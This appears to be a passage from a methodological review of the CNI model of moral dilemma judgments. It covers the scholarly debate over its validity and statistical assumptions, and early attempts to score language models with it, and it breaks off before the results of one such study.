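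One of the original stories did not work. In the abduction dilemma, which Foley's death inspired, switching from a forbidden to a required action made no difference to people's answers in six of the eight original studies and shifted them in the wrong direction in the other two. Gawronski and Ng recommend dropping the story, which leaves 11 stories and 44 dilemmas. Dropping it barely changed the results of the original studies, but researchers still need to check each story separately, because a good overall fit had not revealed the problem.

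All the stories concern harm and care. Gawronski and Ng consider the CNI model less suited to areas such as fairness, because people agree less about which norms apply there and which outcomes are better. A language model's N therefore does not directly measure how it treats rules on honesty or confidentiality.

### How people score

Human scores give some idea of what counts as high or low. Lu and colleagues' participants had a C of 0.12, an N of 0.25 and an I of 0.45. The larger Chinese sample in *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths* had a C of 0.15 and an N of 0.30. Its I was also below 0.5, which means a slight preference for action. Among the groups of American online workers in the eight original studies, C ranged from 0.13 to 0.27, N from 0 to 0.40, and I from 0.44 to 0.61. The group with an N of 0 had strong psychopathic traits.

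These values are surprisingly low. With a C of 0.12 and an N of 0.25, the share of answers that depend on neither consequences nor norms is 0.88 × 0.75, or 66 percent. The model attributes all of these to a general preference for inaction or action, though some may come from careless reading or from details of a story that push people towards the same answer in all four versions. Since I is close to 0.5, these answers divide almost evenly between inaction and action. An I near 0.5 can result from strong preferences that cancel out, for instance if half the respondents nearly always act and the other half almost never do.

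The scores are fairly stable over time. Gawronski and Ng report that when American online workers answered the dilemmas twice, a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.81 for C, 0.84 for N and 0.41 for I. They attribute the lower figure for I partly to weaker agreement between people's answers to different dilemmas. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.53 in the first session and 0.37 in the second for I, compared with 0.69 and 0.73 for C and 0.78 and 0.74 for N. For C and N, answers agreed less across dilemmas than scores did over time, so people may have been repeating their reactions to particular stories as well as showing a general sensitivity to consequences or norms. Conclusions about an individual's preference for inaction are much less secure than those about the other two tendencies.

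The scores also predict other behaviour to some extent. In a Polish study of 702 people that Gawronski and Ng reanalysed, those with a higher C were more willing to sacrifice one person in the trolley dilemmas, and those with a higher N were less willing. C was more strongly related to answers in the switch dilemma, and N to answers in the footbridge dilemma. A preference for inaction predicted only the footbridge answers. This fits the idea that people are less likely to approve of pushing the man partly because norms matter more in that case.

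Two further studies, with 273 and 270 people, tested dishonesty. Participants predicted 70 coin tosses and reported how many they had got right, so they could earn more by lying. People with a higher N reported fewer suspiciously good results, whether the money went to themselves or to charity. C did not predict lying for charity, although people who care about good outcomes might be expected to lie more in that case. The results are encouraging for N, which predicted behaviour outside the stories, but they don't show that C does the same.

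### Judging an action and choosing it

Researchers ask either whether the action is acceptable or whether the respondent would do it. Gawronski and Ng combined the studies that compared the two questions. When people said what they would do, they were less sensitive to norms (r = −0.150) and more inclined towards inaction (r = 0.215) than when they judged what was acceptable. Their sensitivity to consequences was nearly the same for both questions (r = 0.005).

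In the standard dilemma these differences offset each other, because lower sensitivity to norms makes people more willing to sacrifice the one and a stronger preference for inaction makes them less willing. In one of the original studies, people who judged acceptability had a C of 0.20, an N of 0.39 and an I of 0.48, while those who said what they would do had a C of 0.25, an N of 0.33 and an I of 0.61. With these values the equations predict that both groups would accept the standard sacrifice about 45 percent of the time, so a study with only standard dilemmas would probably have found no difference between the questions. With the replication's values, the predictions are 52 percent for acceptability and 47 percent for action, so the differences don't always cancel this closely.

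Researchers comparing a language model with people should therefore ask both the same question. If the model is asked what it would do and the human participants were asked what was acceptable, the difference in wording alone may explain a higher I in the model.

### Inaction and inertia

In a variant called the proCNI model, the parameter I instead measures inertia, the tendency to leave the current course of events as it is. Gawronski and Ng explain that the variant uses only proscriptive norms and varies whether the default is inaction or action. Inertia and a preference for inaction lead to the same answer when the default is inaction, but they differ when the default is action. Suppose the hospital director has already ordered the fatal medication, and the staff will give it unless the director cancels the order. Inertia favours letting the order stand, although the student will die.

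The distinction between inertia and a general reluctance to act could matter for a language model that carries out tasks in many steps. If the model has already begun a harmful task, inertia would make it continue, while a reluctance to act would make it stop.

The proCNI model has no cases in which the norm requires action, so it can't replace the four-condition design. Its N therefore combines conformity to norms with a preference for inaction, as D does. A change in the proCNI model's N could appear in the CNI model as a change in I, so the shared label doesn't make the two models' N scores comparable.

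## Do respondents read the norms and consequences as the designers intended?

Before anyone can calculate C, N and I, the designers of a dilemma must decide which option the norm favours and which has the better consequences. The scores measure sensitivity to norms and consequences only if respondents see the case the same way. Baron and Goodwin (2020) argue in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* that respondents often don't, and that the CNI model misplaces the boundary between norms and inaction.

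### Is avoiding action a moral rule?

The CNI model records strict obedience to the rule "first, do no harm" as a preference for inaction. Baron and Goodwin object that deontological theories mostly prohibit actions, so a bias against harmful action is one form of deontological thinking, and researchers shouldn't treat it as a third factor beside norms and consequences.

Their definition of deontology is meant to explain why people make choices that turn out worse than they could have. In earlier research by Baron and Ilana Ritov, many people opposed a vaccine whose side effects would cause half as many deaths as the disease it prevented. Even if a bias against acting completely explained their opposition, these people would still be accepting a worse outcome for a reason other than consequences.

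The vaccine research also suggests that people object to more than the act itself. They were much less reluctant to vaccinate when the children the vaccine would kill were the same ones who were vulnerable to the disease. The action and the number of deaths had not changed, so much of the original objection must have been to causing a death that would not otherwise have happened.

Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, largely accept the conceptual point, though they still score N and I separately. They concede that calling only N "sensitivity to moral norms" is potentially misleading. In their response, *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2021) concede that other definitions of deontology are reasonable. The rest of this disagreement is mostly about words.

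### What else changes when the norm is reversed

A more serious objection concerns the dilemmas in which the norm requires action. In three of the six original stories, that action is to stop a colleague. In the transplant dilemma, a surgeon can end the life support of a patient in a coma and use his organs to save five accident victims. In the reversed version, a colleague plans to do this, and the surgeon can stop him by informing the hospital director. If the norm against killing a patient is much stronger than the norm to stop someone else from killing him, as Baron and Goodwin argue, then reversing the norm also weakens it.

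The reversal can change the consequences too. In the torture dilemma, a police officer has tried every legal way of making a suspect talk. The suspect has either abducted children, who will soon die of dehydration, or stolen some paintings. In the reversed version, the officer's partner starts to torture the suspect, and the officer can report the partner to a supervisor. Some respondents may favour reporting because they fear legal trouble if they stay silent. Others may worry that the partner will retaliate, or think the partner knows something they don't. The designers did not count these consequences.

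Some stories also contain more than one norm. In the abduction dilemma, a president can pay a ransom to save a journalist from beheading, but the kidnappers will spend the money on weapons. The designers assume that the norm requires paying and that refusing has better consequences. The design would misclassify a respondent who refuses because of a rule against giving in to kidnappers, or one who pays because the publicity around a beheading seems worse than some less certain deaths in a war.

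Gawronski and colleagues say they began with pairs of actions and omissions that have the same immediate result, such as killing someone and letting that person die, and then added wider consequences. They agree that prohibitions tend to be stronger than requirements, but they think the model can measure this difference, because respondents who obey prohibitions more than requirements will have a higher I.

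A numerical example in Baron and Goodwin's 2021 response shows what this implies. Suppose a group acts at the rates in the first row below, and the requirement to act then weakens, which lowers the rate by 20 points in both cases where the norm requires action.

| | Forbidden, beneficial | Forbidden, costly | Required, beneficial | Required, costly | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms equally strong | 50% | 10% | 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
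| Weaker requirement | 50% | 10% | 70% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

The model fits both rows perfectly. N has halved and I has risen by half, although the group's general attitude to inaction is the same. Both sides accept this arithmetic, which counts against reading I simply as a preference for inaction. A high I can also mean that the stories' requirements seemed weaker than their prohibitions. The opposite distortion is also possible, since a later study that let people skip dilemmas found that requirements had a stronger effect than prohibitions. However, Gawronski and Ng suspect that the option to skip produced this result.

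### Answers that defy both the norm and the consequences

In the first of the original CNI studies, people endorsed acting in 29 percent of cases where norms and consequences both opposed it, and rejected acting in 32 percent of cases where both favoured it. Nearly everyone might be expected to choose the favoured option in these congruent cases. In the CNI model, choices against the favoured option reflect a general preference for action or inaction. Baron and Goodwin suspected that many respondents instead disagreed with the designers about the case.

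To test this, they recruited 100 members of a mostly American internet panel and gave them five scenarios, each in four versions. They took the ransom and virus scenarios from the original battery and wrote three new ones, which they tried to make clearer. In one of these, a train is heading for a fallen tree, and the law requires the engineer to stop. Braking suddenly would injure nobody, while hitting the tree would injure some passengers, so the law and the consequences both favour stopping. After choosing what the person in the story should do, participants said which option had the better outcome, whether a moral rule favoured either, and whether either was an omission.

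The table shows how often people's choices went against both the norm and the consequences, first using the experimenters' classification of each and then using the participants' own.

| Scenario | Both oppose acting: experimenters' view | Both oppose acting: participants' view | Both favour acting: experimenters' view | Both favour acting: participants' view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia (new) | 6% | 5% | 14% | 2% |
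| Data release (new) | 23% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Train (new) | 14% | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Ransom (original) | 26% | 7% | 32% | 4% |
| Virus (original) | 26% | 7% | 40% | 9% |

On the two original scenarios, the rate falls from between 26 and 40 percent to between 4 and 9 percent. Participants' comments show some of the ways they had changed the stories. One wanted to fly in specialists from the sick student's home country, and another pointed out that isolating her would stop the virus from spreading. If quarantine works, the fatal medication has no benefit, and the case no longer contains the conflict the designers intended.

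The drop probably overstates how many people read the stories differently from the start, because part of it comes from the counting rule. Under the participants' own classification, an answer defied both factors only if neither of their judgements supported it and at least one opposed it. So someone who agreed with the experimenters about the outcome but saw a rule that supported their answer was no longer counted.

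People may also have adjusted their judgements to fit a choice they had already made, which Baron calls "belief overkill". In 644 of the 1,000 answers to incongruent cases, participants judged that the norm and the consequences favoured the same option, and in 94 percent of those 644 they had chosen that option. Baron and Goodwin acknowledge that the misjudgement could have caused the choice instead, and their data can't show which came first.

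Carelessness explains some of the answers too. In a second experiment, with another 100 people, those who answered faster went against both factors more often (r = −0.63 between response time and the number of such answers). But carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because the same people gave such answers in 28 to 29 percent of the congruent virus cases and in at most 11 percent of the congruent cases from four newly written scenarios.

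Most surprisingly, participants in the first experiment correctly called the second option an omission only 37 percent of the time, and were unsure 49 percent of the time, even though it always began with the words "Do nothing". Several objected that doing nothing is still a choice. People can prefer inaction without having a word for it, but these answers are another sign that participants don't categorize the stories as the designers do.

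### Conforming to a rule without following it

Gawronski and colleagues reply that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of what the scores measure. The CNI model describes how answers change when the facts in the story change, without assumptions about what respondents think. In the terms Gawronski and Ng later used, the scores are meant to capture rule-conforming answers, not rule-following ones.

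They also argue that classifying the dilemmas by respondents' own judgements would be circular. If an answer counted as norm-conforming only when a conscious thought about the norm had produced it, researchers could not use such thoughts to explain why people conform to norms. Baron and Goodwin reply that recognising a norm is different from obeying it, since a person can see that a norm forbids an action and still decide that the consequences matter more. They are right, so asking respondents which norm they see is a legitimate check.

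The reply still successfully defends the scores as descriptions of people's answers. It is less effective when researchers use the scores to infer what people care about, as Gawronski and colleagues do with psychopathy. They interpret the lower N of people with strong psychopathic traits as weaker sensitivity to norms, and take this as evidence that the model is valid.

Baron and Goodwin re-examined data from one of these psychopathy studies. At the highest levels of psychopathy, people acted about equally often in the two kinds of congruent case, as if neither the norm nor the consequences mattered. People with stronger psychopathic traits also favoured the better outcome more in the incongruent cases. This association disappeared once Baron and Goodwin controlled for how often each person went against both the norm and the better outcome in the congruent cases (the regression coefficient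 fell from 0.11 to −0.01).

This pattern could come from careless or unusual reading, or from real indifference to norms and outcomes, because indifferent people would also defy both more often. Gawronski and colleagues favour the second explanation. They generally use attention checks, and they cite evidence that some of the associations with psychopathy occur because people know society's standards but don't apply them. The re-analysis therefore weakens the psychopathy finding but doesn't overturn it.

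### Does each story work?

If thoughts are the wrong test of a dilemma, another test is needed. Gawronski and colleagues propose checking whether people answer as if they agreed with the designers. They point out that the model fitted the data in 21 of their 23 published studies, and N was above zero in all of them except among one group with strong psychopathic traits. They then checked whether changing the norm and changing the consequences each moved answers in the intended direction within each story. The table gives the average percentage of "act" answers across the eight original studies.

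| Story | Forbidden, beneficial | Forbidden, costly | Required, beneficial | Required, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abduction | 64 | 40 | 66 | 28 |
| Transplant | 22 | 18 | 77 | 71 |
| Torture | 69 | 16 | 67 | 43 |
| Assisted suicide | 61 | 28 | 71 | 48 |
| Virus | 28 | 27 | 56 | 46 |
| Vaccine | 56 | 34 | 75 | 63 |

They conclude that every story except abduction works, but the evidence for some of the others is weak. In the transplant dilemma, the consequences moved answers by only about five percentage points, and the effect was not statistically significant in four of the eight studies. In the virus dilemma, people were almost as willing to give the fatal medication to prevent stomach cramps as to prevent deaths. Respondents may have thought that quarantine would contain the virus, or they may have refused to kill the student whatever the benefit. The percentages fit either explanation.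 Averaging such different stories into one score also raises statistical problems.

Differences in how the designers changed the consequences may explain some of this unevenness. Baron and Goodwin point out that the "costly" versions often make the benefit smaller without making it trivial. Without the transplant, the patients face serious lifelong health problems instead of death, and the vaccine saves about as many people as it kills. Someone who accepts the action in these versions may have weighed the consequences carefully and reached a different conclusion from the designers.

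They also consider an N above zero a weak test. It requires only that most respondents agree with the designers or happen to give matching answers for other reasons. A substantial minority could still read the stories differently, and if that minority were larger in one group than in another, the groups would appear to differ in their sensitivity to norms.

### What happens when everyone agrees about the case

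Baron and Goodwin tried to remedy this with clearer dilemmas in a new experiment with 118 people. In one scenario, a health provider plans to offer all its members a screening test that will save 1,000 lives. A newer test would save 1,100 lives, but the provider can afford it for only half of the members, chosen at random. The old test treats members equally, but the new one saves more lives. Baron and Goodwin produced all four types of dilemma by changing which test was already planned and which saved more lives, without involving a colleague or changing the norm. Fewer than 3 percent of the answers to congruent cases went against both fairness and effectiveness.

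This success creates a difficulty for the CNI model. If nobody ever defies both factors, every answer that consequences don't explain must conform to the norm, so N is 1 and there is nothing left from which to estimate I. Suppose that half of a group's answers to the incongruent cases favour equal treatment and half favour saving more lives. The model then gives a C of 0.5 and an N of 1. A second group that cared less about equality would choose the more effective test more often, but its N would still be 1. The model would report a higher C, as if the group cared more about lives. (With norms ahead of consequences in the equations, the difference would appear in N instead.)

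In 2020 Gawronski and colleagues rejected the claim that the model needs answers that go against both the norm and the consequences, and argued that large numbers of them would damage it. Gawronski and Ng now accept that the I parameter can't be estimated reliably without such answers. The clear scenarios still provided two measures from the incongruent cases alone. The tendency to act correlated at 0.31 between the two scenarios in the experiment, and the balance between the norm and the consequences correlated at 0.65. But the balance can't show whether respondents give one factor a lot of weight or the other only a little, which process dissociation was meant to determine.

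This is the most important objection that the exchange did not refute. The four-condition design can separate sensitivity to norms from sensitivity to consequences only if respondents sometimes follow neither. They may do so because they are careless, because they read the story differently from how the designers intended, or because they really prefer not to act, and what the scores mean depends on which reason applies.

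### How a language model may read the stories

The defence of N as a measure of rule-conforming answers works equally well for a language model, because it assumes nothing about what happens inside the respondent. Like a human respondent, a model may also doubt that the medication is the only way to stop the virus, think of quarantine, or see a rule against overriding a colleague where the designers saw a duty to save a life.

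Models sometimes change the dilemma. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) describes unusual responses, including self-sacrifice in a lifeboat dilemma and an unwillingness to be the decision-maker. Several models at first declined to endorse any action, and the researchers recorded a refusal only if the model maintained it after clarification. A model that offers to sacrifice itself has added a third option, much like the participant who wanted to fly in specialists. If the researcher accepts only "yes" or "no", the data won't show this reinterpretation, and the answer will still count towards C, N or I.

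A model may also assume the same consequences even when the prompt states different ones. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compared models' decisions on the same dilemmas with and without a description of the consequences. Depending on the model, the two decisions matched in 73 to 97 percent of cases. The models may have given the consequences little weight, but they may equally have inferred them from the rest of the story. Similarly, a low C could mean that a model gives consequences little weight, or that it relies on consequences it inferred itself instead of those in the prompt.

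A model may also understand what matters in a case and still fail to work out which option is better. *CORDA* (2026) stated an order of moral priorities in the prompt, and some models did not follow it. Models easily satisfied norms such as avoiding direct personal harm, but were less consistent with norms that require comparing options, such as minimising the proportion of people harmed. A model could therefore have a low C because it compares options badly, even if it gives outcomes a great deal of weight. The two lowest-ranked models were small, so this may be less of a problem for the leading systems.

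Baron and Goodwin's participants judged the norm and the consequences after making their choice, which may have influenced their judgements. With a language model, a researcher can avoid this by putting each question in a separate request, so that the prompt contains no earlier choice. The researcher can then rewrite or separately analyse any stories that the model classifies differently from the designers. Agreement shows that the model can recognise the intended norm, but not that the norm guides its choices.

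If a model reads the scenarios as the designers intended, the difficulty with clear cases returns. A model that reads carefully and accepts every stipulation may almost never make a choice that both breaks the norm and leads to the worse outcome. Its N will then be close to 1 even if it chooses the better outcome in most conflicts, so a high N would not by itself be evidence of a strong attachment to rules.

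## Do the statistical assumptions behind the scores hold?

C, N and I depend on assumptions built into the equations, even if every respondent reads the dilemmas as the designers intended. The CNI model puts consequences ahead of norms and uses a single N for both prohibitions and requirements. Researchers also usually fit it to everyone's answers at once, as if a single respondent had given them all. Changing these assumptions can change the scores considerably while the fit stays perfect, so a good fit doesn't justify the assumptions.

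### Consequences first or norms first?

The example language model from the explanation of the CNI equations acted 36, 16, 76 and 56 percent of the time in the four types of dilemma. The equations that put consequences first give it a C of 0.20 and an N of 0.50. Liu and Liao write out the equations for the opposite order, in which norms determine the answer with probability N and consequences can determine it only when norms do not. Changing the norm then shifts the rate of acting by N, so N = 0.56 − 0.16 = 0.40. Changing the consequences shifts it by (1 − N) × C, so C = 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.33.

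| Order | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences first | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Norms first | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Both rows reproduce the four percentages exactly. In both, consequences determine 20 percent of the answers, norms determine 40 percent, and neither determines the other 40 percent. The order changes only what each share is divided by.

Comparing C with N is therefore risky. N is 2.5 times as large as C in the first row, but only 1.2 times in the second. Which of the two is larger can even depend on the order. If consequences determine 30 percent of answers and norms 25 percent, N is larger with consequences first (0.36 against 0.30), and C is larger with norms first (0.40 against 0.25).

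The order can also change comparisons between respondents. Suppose that consequences settle 40 percent of a second language model's answers and norms settle another 40 percent, the same share that norms settled for the first model. The second model's N is 0.67 if consequences come first, so it seems more sensitive to norms than the first model, but both models have an N of 0.40 if norms come first.

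Baron and Goodwin argued that switching the order had reversed some findings. Gawronski and colleagues replied that Baron and Goodwin's re-analysis had not used the CNI model. When they re-analysed all the data from the original CNI article with norms first, every result held. This is a good answer for those data, where C was never above 0.27, so dividing by 1 − C changed N only moderately. It is less reassuring for a respondent with a C of 0.8, whose N would be five times as large with consequences first as with norms first.

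Liu and Liao also doubt that people consider consequences and norms in sequence, because someone who stopped at the consequences would never feel torn. In *Norm conflicts and morality*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) asked 1,013 people to rate how torn they felt after each dilemma on a seven-point scale. Ratings were about two points higher for incongruent cases than for congruent ones. Gawronski and colleagues claim only that the scores describe people's answers, and this doesn't invalidate that claim. But it removes one possible reason for putting either consequences or norms first.

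*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a 2025 critique of dual-process theory, identifies a further assumption in these trees, that an influence always produces the answer consistent with it once it is engaged. Suppose a language model considers outcomes in 40 percent of its answers but picks the worse option in a quarter of those. This adds 30 percentage points to its rate of acting when acting is beneficial and 10 when acting is costly, so its C is 0.20. A model that considered outcomes in 20 percent of its answers and always picked the better option in those would have the same C.

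### When prohibitions and requirements differ in strength

Invariance is the assumption that a parameter has the same value in every type of dilemma. Baron and Goodwin's example of a weakened requirement showed that unequal norms can raise I. A second calculation shows that the data provide little information about this inequality.

Suppose a respondent has a C of 0.2, an I of 0.5 (no general preference for inaction), and an N of 0.7 for norms that forbid the action but 0.3 for norms that require it. The respondent acts in 32 percent of cases where the action is forbidden and beneficial overall, 12 percent where it is forbidden and harmful overall, 72 percent where it is required and beneficial, and 52 percent where it is required and harmful. The CNI model, which has a single N, fits these figures perfectly with a C of 0.2, an N of 0.5 and an I of 0.7. The fitted N is midway between the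 two true values, and the difference between them shows up as a strong preference for inaction that the respondent doesn't have.

Other combinations fit equally well.

| N when the norm forbids acting | N when the norm requires acting | I |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

In the last row, requirements have more than twice the effect of prohibitions. The four percentages can't show which norm is stronger, and collecting more answers of the same kind wouldn't help.

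### Testing invariance with a skip option

To estimate separate values, researchers need more information from each dilemma. In *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer got it by letting people skip a dilemma when they were undecided. Their CNIS model adds a parameter S for skipping and assumes that people skip only when neither consequences nor norms have settled the answer, so the skip rate is (1 − C) × (1 − N) × S.

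The skip rate thus shows how many answers remain unsettled in each type of dilemma. With an S of 0.2, the respondent with unequal norms would skip 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 4.8 percent of dilemmas in which the norm forbids acting and 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 11.2 percent of those in which it requires acting. If N were 0.5 for both types, the respondent would skip 8 percent of each.

The first experiment had 486 participants after exclusions. Each judged 40 dilemmas, made up of ten stories in four versions. In the rewritten vaccine story, a doctor can make a vaccine only by infecting 100 people, who will die. The vaccine will save either 500 lives or 100. In the versions where the norm requires action, a plan to use the vaccine is already in place, and the doctor can veto it. Participants judged whether infecting the people, or vetoing the plan, was acceptable.

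A model with two values of N and four of C predicted the answers better than one with a single value of each. N was 0.16 higher for requirements than for prohibitions (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.27), the opposite of what Baron and Goodwin's argument had implied. C also varied, and was close to zero when the norm required an action that led to the worse outcome. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer suspect that the wording caused this low value, because choosing the better outcome in those cases meant judging it unacceptable to stop a harmful plan, effectively a double negative.

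They suggest that requirements had more effect because mentioning a veto hints that something is wrong with the plan. Gawronski and Ng object that the same asymmetry appeared in stories that don't involve stopping anyone else. They suspect that the skip option produced the result, since the result conflicts with a large body of research on omission bias. They also point out that 74.0 percent of the skips were in incongruent cases. These cases show whether someone puts norms or consequences first, so skipping them removes the most informative answers.

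In a second experiment with 1,040 people, one group read that people typically skip at most 10 percent of the time, and the other read that they skip at least 25 percent. The first group skipped 3.9 percent of the dilemmas and the second skipped 12.8 percent, but C, N and I did not differ reliably between the groups. More skipping therefore doesn't seem to distort the other scores much. However, both groups were allowed to skip, so the experiment can't show how people would have answered without that option.

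The 74 percent figure is also a problem for the CNIS model. If C and N were invariant, the skip rate would be the same in all four types of dilemma, and about half of the skips would come from incongruent cases. The model can explain a higher share only by lowering C or N in those cases. But people may skip them because they care about both the norm and the consequences, in which case the lower values would be misleading.

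Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) address this with their Conflict model. In incongruent cases, a respondent may detect a conflict and either resolve it or skip the dilemma. If they resolve it, they follow consequences with probability C / (C + N), so with a C of 0.2 and an N of 0.5, they would follow consequences in 29 percent of resolved conflicts. This model predicted people's answers better than the CNIS model. People were also more likely to skip a dilemma when they felt torn, which supports interpreting many skips as unresolved conflict.

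The new study also used different stories, which set one death against either five lives or a trivial benefit. Where the norm required action, an assistant had chosen the harmful option, and the respondent could overrule the assistant without defying a colleague or superior. C and N still varied between types of dilemma. A further experiment compared 297 people who had two options with 308 who could also skip. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer concluded that the format with the skip option is better.

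The case against invariance is now fairly strong for dilemmas with a skip option. Nobody can test invariance directly in the original two-option task, but Gawronski and Ng accept that the concern may be justified there too. The problem may make little practical difference, since the versions with and without invariance gave similar average scores and similar correlations with psychopathy and gender in the first experiment. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer warn that this may not hold for other data, and nobody has shown that it holds for language models.

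### Respondents who are too consistent

A respondent who always chooses the better outcome acts in 100, 0, 100 and 0 percent of cases across the four types, which gives a C of 1. N is the effect of the norm divided by 1 − C, which here is zero divided by zero, so every value of N and I fits equally well. A respondent who always follows the norm has an N of 1 and a C of 0, but I is undefined because no answers remain to estimate it from. If the calculation started with norms, C would be undefined as well.

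Scores close to these limits exist but can be extremely unstable. Imagine two language models that each answer 100 dilemmas of each type.

| | Forbidden, beneficial | Forbidden, costly | Required, beneficial | Required, costly | C | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language model | 98 | 0 | 100 | 2 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Second language model | 98 | 2 | 98 | 2 | 0.96 | 0 |

They differ in four answers out of 400, yet one has the highest possible N and the other the lowest. A researcher who reported only the scores would say they have opposite attitudes to norms, although both nearly always choose the better outcome.

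The lower limit causes a different problem. C and N are probabilities, so they can't be negative, even if a respondent acts more often when acting does more harm. In the abduction story, making the action required instead of forbidden lowered the average rate of acting by five percentage points across the original studies. The CNI model can't represent this reversed effect, and the closest possible value of N is zero.

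This limit also pushes individual scores upwards. Someone who answers 24 dilemmas at random has a true C of 0, and chance is as likely to move the estimate below zero as above it. If the program replaces negative estimates with zero, the average C of many such people will be about 0.08. That error is substantial, since some groups of real participants have a C of only 0.12. The error is much smaller when researchers estimate one C from a whole group's answers, because chance then has far less effect on the estimate.

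### Scores from simple differences

Liu and Liao's CAN algorithm does not use the tree. Its C score is the rate of acting when acting is beneficial minus the rate when it is harmful, averaged over the two kinds of norm. Its N score is the rate of acting when the norm requires it minus the rate when the norm forbids it, averaged over the two kinds of consequence. A third score, A, is the overall rate of acting, so a value below 0.5 means the respondent more often does nothing.

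For the language model that acts in 36, 16, 76 and 56 percent of cases:

C = (0.36 − 0.16 + 0.76 − 0.56) / 2 = 0.20

N = (0.76 − 0.36 + 0.56 − 0.16) / 2 = 0.40

A = (0.36 + 0.16 + 0.76 + 0.56) / 4 = 0.46

C matches the CNI model's C when consequences come first in that model, and N matches its N when norms come first. The formulas for C and N don't require choosing an order, and both scores can be negative. The respondent who always chooses the better outcome has a C of 1, an N of 0 and an A of 0.5. The two nearly identical language models have N scores of 0.02 and 0. The formulas also work with ratings on a scale, whereas the CNI model requires yes/no answers.

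The I score describes only the answers that consequences and norms don't determine, however few there are. The A score is close to 0.5 whenever consequences and norms determine nearly all the answers, even if the respondent always chooses inaction in the rest, so it is not simply the reverse of I.

Liu and Liao rescored the ten original data sets (five studies, each with a replication) and reached almost the same conclusions about differences between groups. The results for psychopathy were less consistent. The CNI model had linked psychopathy to a weaker preference for inaction in both studies, but psychopathy did not reliably correlate with A in either.

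Gawronski and Ng say the main drawback of CAN scores is that they often correlate strongly with one another, so a real difference in one can produce a spurious difference in another. They advise researchers analysing one score to control statistically for the other two. Some of this correlation follows from the formulas. C + N always equals the rate of acting when consequences and norms both favour it minus the rate when both oppose it. If everyone answers these congruent cases perfectly, C + N is 1 for everyone, so anyone with a higher C must have a lower N.

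The CAN algorithm doesn't solve the problem that Baron and Goodwin found with clear dilemmas. When respondents differ only in how they resolve conflicts, the CNI model attributes the whole difference to C, or to N if the model puts norms first. The CAN algorithm divides the difference equally between C and N, which is no better at showing whether one respondent cares more about norms or less about outcomes.

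The CAN algorithm also assumes invariance. For the respondent whose N is 0.7 for prohibitions and 0.3 for requirements, it gives an A of 0.42, which again looks like a preference for inaction.

### Pooling answers from different people and stories

Many CNI studies, including Lu and colleagues' study of 127 participants, combine all the answers in a group and estimate one set of scores. These scores may not match the average participant's. Suppose half of a group has a C of 0.8 and an N of 0, the other half has a C of 0 and an N of 0.5, and everyone has an I of 0.5. The average N is 0.25, but the CNI model fits the combined answers perfectly with an N of 0.42. People whose answers rarely depend on consequences count for more, because they provide most of the answers from which the model estimates N. The CAN algorithm avoids this distortion because its scores are simple differences, whose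 average is the same whether researchers combine the answers before or after scoring.

Pooling can also make results look more certain than they are. If 100 people answer six similar dilemmas and each person gives the same answer to all six, their 600 answers contain no more information than 100. The standard error of a rate near 50 percent is then 5 percentage points, but an analysis that treats the answers as independent would put it at 2. This probably explains part of a discrepancy in Liu and Liao's re-analysis of the first original study, where the gender difference in N was 0.73 standard deviations in the pooled CNI analysis but 0.39 when they compared individual CAN scores.

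Hierarchical models handle variation between people by estimating each person's parameters together with the distribution of those parameters in the group. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer use a version that lets the parameters correlate, so that people with a high C can tend to have a low N. A person with few answers gets an estimate closer to the group average. For example, if people's true rates of acting have a mean of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points, someone who acted in all six of six cases would get an estimate of about 60 percent, not 100. Someone who always chooses the better outcome would also get an estimate of N, but it would be based almost entirely on other people's answers.

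Scores vary between stories as well as between people. The CAN formulas give very different scores for the six original stories when applied to the average rates of acting that Gawronski and colleagues published.

| Story | C | N | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abduction | 0.31 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| Transplant | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Torture | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Assisted suicide | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
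| Virus | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Vaccine | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

C and N both average 0.21. The vaccine story comes close to both averages, but some of the others are far off. Someone who used only the transplant story would conclude that people follow norms and hardly consider consequences, while the torture story suggests nearly the opposite.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's hierarchical models still combine the stories. The models could include variation between stories, but the researchers note that each participant would have to answer many more dilemmas. A language model can easily answer thousands, provided researchers write enough different stories.

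## What have these designs found when applied to language models?

Researchers have rarely applied these designs to language models. Only one published study appears to have estimated C, N and I for them, and the three open models it tested were well behind the leading models by late 2026. A second study used the four types of dilemma but compared ratings instead of estimating the parameters. Nobody seems to have published U and D scores or CAN scores for a language model, or used any of these methods on a leading model of 2026.

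### Three open models and 48 dilemmas

Wu and Deng (2025), in *What Counts Underlying LLMs’ Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, tested Alibaba's Qwen-1.5-14B, Meta's Llama3-8B and DeepSeek-R1. The first two are small models. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Wu and Deng ran it on their own hardware with a program called Ollama and don't state its size. Ollama also offers much smaller models under the same name, so the model they tested may have been one of those.

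Wu and Deng gave each model the extended battery of 12 stories, each in four versions. They instructed the model to make a decision, answer "yes" or "no" without explanation, and rate its certainty from 1 to 7, but each story ended with a question about whether an action, such as vetoing a ransom payment, was acceptable. They asked each of the 48 questions ten times at temperature 0 with a note that nobody could observe the decision, and ten times with a note that two people could, which gave 480 answers per model in each condition.

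The table shows how often each model accepted the action, along with the estimated scores.

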